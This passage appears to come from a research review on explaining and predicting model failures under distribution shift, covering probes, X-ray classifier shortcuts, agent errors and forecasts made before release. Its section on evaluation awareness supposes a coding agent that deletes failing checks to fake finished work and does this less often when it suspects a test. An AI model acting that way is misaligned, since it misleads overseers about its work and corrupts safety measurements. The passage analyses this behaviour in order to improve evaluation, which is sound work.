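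If 15 of 16 verified prompts give the expected name, S is 0.94 and "Li Bai" is probably right. If only 9 do, S is 0.56 and the transplanted position has little control over the answer, so the model may have produced "Li Bai" in some other way.

This check can miss a consistent mistake. If the model had wrongly computed "second" and answered "Du Fu", the transplants would all favour the second name and S would be high. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to be taken from the test prompt instead of the model's answer, which would expose the mistake. But anyone who can read the position off the prompt already knows the right name and could compare it directly with the model's answer.

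### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, with two shifts each. Besides the two-name task, the model had to judge whether a price fell between two limits, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and follow an instruction to pretend it didn't know the Harry Potter books. The shifts changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as spelling or the currency symbol. The researchers deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate.

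They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own output, and with an ordinary probe. They trained the probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the end of the prompt. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC scores for one shift per task:

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
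|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, now Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price limits, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| City's country, template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. (The individual scores suggest that this means percentage points, or about 0.14 on the AUROC scale.)

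Testing only on familiar inputs would have made the ordinary probe look better than counterfactual simulation. On the original price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. After the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. A probe can learn a shortcut, just as the model it monitors can, because it can use any activation pattern that correlates with right answers in its training data, including patterns that depend on irrelevant details.

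Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in several ways, so its success doesn't show by itself that causal features are better predictors. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on activations from where they had found the causal variables. On the three tasks where this meant probing a different location, the probe improved in all six shifted settings. With Chinese names, for example, its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.81. This is good evidence that location matters, although finding the right one took extra work and prior knowledge of the task.

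Confidence also became less useful as the task got harder. In one set of tests, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in another country. When the examples came from Suriname instead of Vietnam, the model's accuracy dropped from 89% to 72%, and the AUROC for one version of the confidence score dropped from 0.90 to 0.69. The AUROC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

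Counterfactual simulation was less impressive on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. Researchers don't know how the model answers questions in all of these subjects, so Huang and colleagues relied on the one thing the questions share, that the model must pick an option by its position in a list. On the original questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below confidence at 0.81. When the researchers added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation scored 0.81 and confidence 0.77.

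The position variable can show whether the model has clearly selected an option, but the signal may be just as clear when the model selects the wrong one because it lacks the relevant legal or algebraic knowledge. Counterfactual simulation is therefore likely to help most when researchers already understand the steps of a task, which they don't for many real tasks.

### Larger models judging code

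Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same approach on two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered yes or no to whether each program was correct. These verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when correct and incorrect programs counted equally. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were wrong. In some tests, they trained a predictor on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another.

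They located a part of the activations that controlled the verdict and used it in two ways. One was counterfactual simulation. The other was a value probe, a technique also from Huang and colleagues, which reads that part directly and measures how clearly it indicates yes or no. The AUROC scores, averaged over Python, C++ and Java, were:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
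|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods lost much less accuracy than the ordinary probe when the language changed. The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by a statistically significant average of 0.04. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

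None of the methods transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems. Predictors trained for Qwen3-Coder on competition puzzles scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, on practical tasks that use software libraries. Confidence, which needs no training, scored 0.55.

Much of the gain for Qwen3-Coder came from identifying problems on which the model's verdicts were generally unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every trained method scored about 0.62 after a change of language. A developer could use these predictors to decide which problems need proper testing, but they would be little help in choosing between ten solutions to one problem.

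For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe did just as well without the transplants. But the choice of which part of the activations to read did matter. After a change of language, the part the researchers had located scored 0.70 to 0.75, while randomly chosen parts with the same number of dimensions scored 0.48 to 0.61.

A part of the network can control a model's verdict almost completely and still look the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, parts with more control tended to predict errors better, until control was nearly perfect. But in some layers of gpt-oss, transplants changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, while value probes there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random parts. In two earlier layers, transplants worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the probes scored 0.56 to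 0.68.

Other recent results on internal signals are also mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes beat output-based measures on questions designed around common misconceptions, but only match those measures on standard questions. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) finds that small internal interventions disturb wrong answers more easily than right ones. The difference is modest, with an AUROC of 0.62 in one test of Qwen2.5-7B. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to predict errors on multiple-choice questions, but many of the predictive features are tied to format, topic or the arrangement of the options. Such features could easily stop predicting errors when the format changes.

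### Counting brackets or matching them

Li and colleagues used a simpler version of the bracket-matching languages, with only one type of bracket. They trained 270 small models to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j brackets, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string.

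- Counting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string "(())" is true under both rules, and "(()))" is false under both. They disagree on "())(":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no strings like this, so the researchers used 1,000 of them as the out-of-distribution test. They scored the models by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts gets 0%.

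All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on new ones about a quarter scored exactly 0% and about a tenth scored 90% or more. Another 18 models judged the new strings almost entirely by their first bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted about half of the false ones. The researchers suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

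To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers ran it on familiar strings and measured how much each head attended to each bracket from the final position, where the model makes its decision. Some heads' attention separated the positions where o(j) − c(j) was negative from the rest. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head, and the rest followed the nesting rule without one that the researchers could recognise.

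The researchers also tested the prediction on held-out models. The presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85, but a predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and weight decay did better, at 0.95. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In some cases, it and the number of layers almost determined which rule a model learned. For example, every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count.

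The predictor's AUROC fell to 0.54 when the held-out models had a combination of layers and weight decay it hadn't seen, while hierarchical heads still gave 0.73. The models' internals were therefore most useful when knowing how the models were trained didn't help.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

We might expect hierarchical heads to carry out the nesting rule. To check, Li and colleagues made every head pay equal attention to all earlier positions, which removes its usual pattern. The effect depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had:

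- A violation-detecting head attends more to positions where o(j) − c(j) is negative. In models with these heads, ablation lowered accuracy on the new strings, as expected.
- A sign-matching head attends to negative positions if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions if it doesn't. In models with these heads, ablation raised accuracy on the new strings.

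The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less well. The researchers suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Ablating one head at a time had a weaker effect in the same direction.

The researchers found this result when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which was the basis for their predictions, ablating either type of head tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings changed type, consistently attending to violations on the new ones. The experiment shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that all the heads used for the prediction worked against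 the rule.

Ablating these attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between the effects of ablation on familiar and new strings was 0.24. The correlation may be this low partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. The result also suggests that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In either case, finding that ablating a component has no effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the component is unimportant elsewhere.

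### Turning sentences into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the prediction with 79 somewhat larger models that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right with a linear rule, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, moving the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentences, both rules always moved the same word.

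For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so knowing how they were trained would not help predict which rule each one learned.

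The researchers looked for attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. They found at least one such head in 59 models. Of these, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on the new sentences. Among all the models that followed this rule, 85% had such a head.

These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule, including 45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. Guessing "hierarchical" for every model would be right 67% of the time, and guessing it only for models with the head would raise this to about 72%. The head's presence therefore gives some information about which rule a model follows, but less than the 76% precision suggests.

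Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. As far as these interventions could show, the pattern here neither supported the rule nor worked against it.

### Predicting answers and predicting rules

Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. The heads in the question experiment predicted the rule, but ablating them had no effect, so they look like counterexamples. Backup mechanisms could be masking a real effect. The two studies can also both be right, because they involve different kinds of prediction.

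Within one model, a feature that the model doesn't use can correlate with right answers while the inputs stay similar, but nothing maintains that correlation when the inputs change. This is probably what happened to the ordinary probe when the currency symbol changed. Across many models, a head and a rule can correlate because the same training run produced both. Researchers examine the head only on familiar inputs, so this correlation doesn't have to hold on new inputs, but it does have to hold when the way the models are trained changes. It weakened when Li and colleagues tested it on unseen training settings.

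The methods would also be useful at different times. Counterfactual simulation needs the activations for the unfamiliar input itself, so it can flag a doubtful answer as soon as the model gives it, but it can't identify beforehand which kinds of input will cause errors. It explains failures by the model not clearly computing the position. Researchers can measure whether that happens, but this doesn't explain why Chinese names disturb the computation.

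Li and colleagues made their predictions before the models saw any unfamiliar input, which is closer to what a developer needs before release. But their method makes one prediction for a whole model and can't identify individual errors. It also relied on many models whose behaviour was already known, and on knowing which rules the models might have learned. A company with one large model usually has neither. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to large models, where individual heads matter less.

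A competition planned for NeurIPS in December 2026 combines features of both designs. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict whether a model that has solved a difficult mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. Entrants can use the model's activations and output probabilities. The predictions are about individual problems, as in counterfactual simulation, but also about inputs the model has not yet seen.

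In the organisers' early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were large, at 7.5 and 10 percentage points. Entrants don't have to identify causal features, so the competition could show whether such features predict better than confidence does on problems whose mechanisms nobody has worked out in advance.

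### Building an input that misleads a model

A detailed account of a mechanism can also suggest new inputs that should make a model fail. Lee and colleagues hope researchers will use interpretability this way, to write tests aimed at a model's weak points before anyone has seen it fail there. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

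One study examined how a language model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is harder for a model than for a person, because the model receives text in chunks that don't show how long a line is. The study found that the model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and then checks whether the next word will fit. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the current line had 42 and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. It gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

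Some of the attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On other kinds of text, the researchers found that these heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This marker appears in records of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting from it. The researchers therefore expected that "@@" in ordinary prose would make the heads attend to it instead of the previous line break, causing the model to misjudge the length of the line.

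The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. The researchers then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely output. A few strings, mostly ones associated with code or used to separate text, lowered the probability much more. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the earlier line break also tended to lower it more.

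This is a harder test than predicting errors on an existing set of inputs, because the researchers used the mechanism to choose an input few people would have thought to try. But they predicted the effect of only one string and found the other damaging ones by trial and error. The main comparison also used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often stray code markers cause errors in real documents.

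Another possible explanation is that strings like "@@" make the model treat the text as code, where it might expect line breaks in different places. That fits less well with a further test, in which "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could leave "@@" in the prompt but force the counting heads to keep their original attention pattern. If distraction is the cause, the model should go back to predicting a line break.

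## Do failure explanations carry over to real deployment?

Researchers chose the inputs for most of the tests discussed so far, including the "@@" experiment on line breaks. In deployment, inputs come from users and tools and keep changing after release.

### What deployment changes

Some changes only alter how often a known failure occurs. Others bring a cause that the original explanation doesn't cover. Most kinds of change can do either:

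| What changes | A known failure becomes more or less common | A new cause appears |
|---|---|---|
| Population | More patients have a disease the model already tends to miss | Children arrive at a clinic whose model learned only from adults |
| Frequency of each input type | More questions contain negation | A type of question arrives that was absent before |
| Tools and long interactions | More steps give the same mistake more chances to happen | A tool returns an error message that the model misunderstands |
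| Model updates | The new version makes an old mistake less often | The new version has a habit that no earlier version had |
| Suspicion of being tested | The model avoids a known failure during tests | The suspicion itself makes the model refuse a harmless task |

When only the mix of inputs changes, the explanation still holds, and a developer can recalculate the expected errors, as the engineer did for her negation questions. If the errors have a new cause, the developer needs a new explanation, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

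Agents are models that carry out a task through a series of steps, so longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 2% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it will make that mistake at least once in about 64% of 50-step tasks.

A developer can update a hosted model without the user doing anything. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) sent 2,783 decisions to JEV, a model that its developer hosts online, and sent them again five days later. About 100 answers had changed. An explanation of a hosted model's failures therefore needs a date and, where the developer gives one, a version number.

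### Hospital-specific cues in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides an early, clear case of an explanation tested in new settings. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. A classifier trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

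They suspected that the classifier was partly recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

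A classifier that can use a cue may not do so, so Zech and colleagues tested whether theirs used the hospital as a cue. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. If the classifier did use the hospital as a cue, a more uneven split should raise its score on those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

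| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The prediction held in both directions. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy at one new hospital, because the researchers controlled the suspected cause. It is less certain that the shortcut made the classifier perform worse in Indiana than one trained on the balanced set, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the balanced and most unbalanced sets overlap.

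The explanation also doesn't account for every drop. A classifier trained at one hospital can't learn that another has more pneumonia, yet the one trained only at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and its pneumonia labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. There may also have been shortcuts within Mount Sinai, because a network could perfectly distinguish its inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

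### Markers, shoulders and COVID-19

During the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from NIH. They measured an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from these sources and 0.76 on images from Spain. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on held-out Spanish images to 0.70 on the first collection.

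They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler classifiers had the same problem. The positive labels also differed slightly between the two collections, since some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. The drop remained when they counted only the patients in whom a radiologist saw such signs.

To test one suspected shortcut, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one. Random patches of the same size almost never changed the output as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate.

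A drop in a classifier's performance at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut, but good performance there doesn't rule one out. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their collections, so a classifier could keep using that difference. Chest drains, which indicate a collapsed lung, are another example. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, and reports that other researchers found the same pattern in a second collection.

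Because drains are a common treatment, this shortcut may work at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that it could fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. The explanation "it relies on drains" therefore predicts more missed cases in the emergency department than in other departments, but not necessarily worse average performance at the next hospital.

### What later X-ray studies add

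Performance doesn't always drop sharply between hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025, several of which report only small drops. For example, the performance of a classifier that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. Shortcuts also depend on how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the correct label in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

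*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one condition at a time to normal X-rays. All four classifiers tested then raised their scores for other conditions as well. This suggests that the classifiers use signs of one illness to predict others, a shortcut unrelated to the hospital. But the generator often added an enlarged heart when asked for something else, so some of the increases may have been correct.

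Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited images. If the shortcut had been causing errors, this should have helped on data from new hospitals, and it did for five of six conditions. However, the new classifier tended to make the opposite error, underestimating one condition when another was present, because each edited training image had only one condition added.

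In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heatmaps can warn doctors about individual errors. They trained two classifiers at NIH and examined 303,768 decisions from each, across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heatmap, they divided the share of highlighting that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. A higher value should be reassuring if a classifier is right more often when it relies on the chest area of the image.

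The table gives AUROC scores for telling one classifier's correct positive findings from its incorrect ones. The last column shows the effect of adding the heatmap measure to an error detector that used confidence and the consistency of the classifier's output when the image was mirrored. The researchers fitted this detector at NIH.

| Test data | Confidence | Heatmap on the chest | Change from adding the heatmap |
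|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In Hanoi, the heatmaps contained some information but made the detector worse. At NIH, after accounting for the other signals, findings with more highlighting on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector rated them as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases, since the heatmaps were nearly useless within individual diseases at both sites. Refitting the detector on local data didn't produce a reliable improvement.

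One failure in the same study had a simpler cause. The cut-off score chosen at NIH was wrong for Stanford, so the classifier found only 1 of Stanford's 121 cases of fluid in the lungs (edema), although it still ranked cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83). Someone who blamed a shortcut might have retrained the classifier, even though choosing a new cut-off would have recovered many of the cases.

Average AUROC on the same ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels are a likely reason, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from written reports. A change in labeling can therefore hide a real decline in performance or look like an improvement.

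### Choosing a language model from ten examples

A developer about to use a model in a new domain may have time to label only a few examples. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (EACL 2023), Singhal, Forristal and colleagues asked whether explanations of the models' outputs on ten examples could reveal which of several models would do best.

One of their tests used sentence pairs such as "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" and "The manager knew the athlete". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model will get this wrong if it assumes that a sentence implies any shorter string of words it contains. The researchers used highlighting methods to measure how much each model relied on the shared words, and predicted that models relying on them more would do worse. They compared this method with counting each model's right answers on the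 ten examples.

The table shows how often each approach correctly ranked two models that had the same design but different amounts of training on the new kind of data.

| New data | Accuracy on ten examples | Best explanation-based score | Other explanation-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 57–76% |
| Shorter string contained in a sentence | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50–69% |
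| Clause contained in a sentence | 81.6% | 87.1% | 51–75% |

The best scores beat accuracy, but only slightly on two of the three datasets. The researchers had designed each winning score around the weakness they knew the dataset targeted. A developer who didn't know what would change could easily have picked another score and done much worse than with accuracy. The model's average confidence was a poor guide, and on the paraphrases it put 91% of the pairs in the wrong order.

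Explanations helped most when two models were almost equally good. On an artificial task, one pair had true accuracies of 95% and 98%. Two such models will often get the same number of answers right on ten examples, and accuracy ranked them correctly only 58% of the time. An explanation-based score that focused on the relevant words ranked them correctly every time.

When the models had different designs, the results varied from pair to pair. One score always ranked a certain pair in the wrong order and almost always ranked another in the right order, whichever ten examples the researchers drew. The score reflected a stable difference between the designs, but that difference didn't consistently go with better performance.

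### Agents that read correctly and act wrongly

Li, Krishnan and Padman studied models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. Such a model may choose badly because it got wrong what has happened so far, or it may have got this right and still chosen badly. To tell these cases apart, the researchers asked each model factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was carrying.

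One study tested 17 fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The proposed explanation was that these systems mostly fail at deciding what to do.

JEV chose wrong actions more often when it misread a situation, even though most of its wrong actions followed a correct reading. It chose wrongly in 38% of the situations it misread and in 21% of those it read correctly. It read 83% of all situations correctly, meaning that it answered every question correctly. If misreading had no connection with wrong actions, about 83% of its wrong actions would have followed a correct reading, but 73% did.

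The researchers then generated 1,200 situations in which the answers to the factual questions were enough to determine the right action. Given only the facts, JEV always chose correctly. Given the full history, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time, although it could still answer almost all the factual questions. If the trouble was combining scattered facts, putting JEV's own answers in one place should help. The researchers tried this on the generated situations and on 2,783 from the original benchmark:

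| What JEV received | Accuracy, generated situations | Accuracy, benchmark situations |
|---|---|---|
| History alone | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| History and its own answers | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| History and the correct answers | 97.4% | 84.6% |

The remedy nearly solved the generated problems but made little difference to the others. On the benchmark, JEV's own answers to the questions added 2.1 points, but listing the questions without answers added 1.8. In the household simulation, telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. The original explanation was right for the situations built to test it, but many of the benchmark errors seem to happen because JEV doesn't work out what to do next.

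The explanation also didn't apply to every model. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors on the generated situations, so it mostly failed by misreading them. Giving it its own answers hardly helped, because those answers contained the same misreadings. Even the benchmark situations came from simulators and recorded tasks, so an explanation that held there would still need testing on a deployed agent.

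### Forecasts made before release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take past conversations and have a new model write new responses to replace the originals. They look through these for new kinds of misbehaviour and measure how often known kinds occur. That rate is their forecast, which they check after release by measuring real conversations the same way.

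The work covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from its use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

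Predicting the size of a rate was harder. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about 10, which could be enough to change a decision about whether to release a model.

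These forecasts are a demanding baseline for failure explanations. They don't test explanations themselves, because they don't depend on knowing why a model misbehaves. An explanation would add value by identifying which conversations will go wrong, or by predicting failures that past conversations can't reveal, such as those involving a tool users don't have yet. Replayed conversations also contain what people wrote to an earlier model, and people may write differently to the new one.

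OpenAI points out that people's use of AI has changed in the past few years, so older public conversations may not produce the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current use. Outside researchers who rely on public collections could therefore make worse forecasts than a developer with recent data.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a coding agent deletes failing checks to make its work look finished. It does this in 4% of tasks when it sees no sign of a test and in 1% when it does. If 80% of a laboratory's test tasks look artificial, the measured rate will be

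0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%.

If only 5% of real tasks look artificial, the rate in use will be about 3.9%, more than twice as high, even though the model and its reasons for deleting checks are the same.

This can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. Suppose they suspect that tight deadlines cause the behaviour, so they add "You have ten minutes" to the prompt, and the rate falls. They might conclude that deadlines don't matter, when the rate fell because the added sentence made the task look like a test. To check, they could add an equally artificial sentence that doesn't mention a deadline and see whether the rate falls by the same amount.

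Replaying real conversations reduces the problem because they contain few signs of a test. OpenAI found that its simulated deployments were much closer to real use than traditional tests were on measures of evaluation awareness. Agents are harder to test this way because a replay has to imitate their tools' responses, and an unconvincing imitation could reveal the test. Researchers also can't rely on a model's output to show that it has detected signs of a test, and the CHIVE results suggest that activation tools may not show this either.

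### What a test in deployment needs

Funders have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, calls for evaluations with predictive validity, meaning their results predict behaviour in deployment. Its questions include which signals best predict later misbehaviour and what would disprove the claim that a method is reliable enough to base decisions on.

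The engineer could test her negation explanation in deployment. She would again record her predictions in advance, this time before release and with the date and the model's version. She would also state where the explanation should apply, for example to English questions about documents of up to ten pages. If customers upload whole books, errors on those wouldn't count against her explanation, but she couldn't claim that it covers them.

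She also needs a rule for when to give up the explanation. In her original data, the error rate was almost eight times as high on negation questions as on others. She might decide to withdraw the explanation if the 95% confidence interval for this ratio in the new data is entirely below 3. Suppose she marks 400 answers of each kind and finds error rates of 10% on negation questions and 5% on others. The ratio is 2, but the interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.4, so she can't yet rule out 3. With the same rates in 800 answers of each kind, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.9, and she would withdraw the explanation. She should also fix the number of answers beforehand.

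The answers used to test an explanation have to come from a random sample of real use, not from complaints. Suppose the model makes 200 errors on negation questions and 300 on others. Wrong answers about negation often look reasonable, so users report only 2% of them, compared with 20% of the rest. The company would receive 4 complaints about negation and 60 about other errors, so negation would seem to account for about 6% of the errors when it actually accounts for 40%. If the company then told its staff to watch for negation errors, the reports could easily overstate negation's share instead.

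Even a developer's own records can leave out some users. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and those people may use the models differently from everyone else.

Benchmarks can also mark good actions as wrong, and an explanation of those "errors" would explain the benchmark's marking rather than a failure of the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman checked the actions that their benchmark had marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly. They searched through the possible next moves and found that the action was one of the best available in 34% of these cases in the household simulation and 96% in one of the text games.

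Acting on an explanation can also make it impossible to test. If the company sends every negation question to a person, it will stop seeing the model's errors on those questions, so it can't tell whether the explanation still holds after the next update. It could have the model answer a random sample of them without showing customers the answers, and check those answers against the person's replies.
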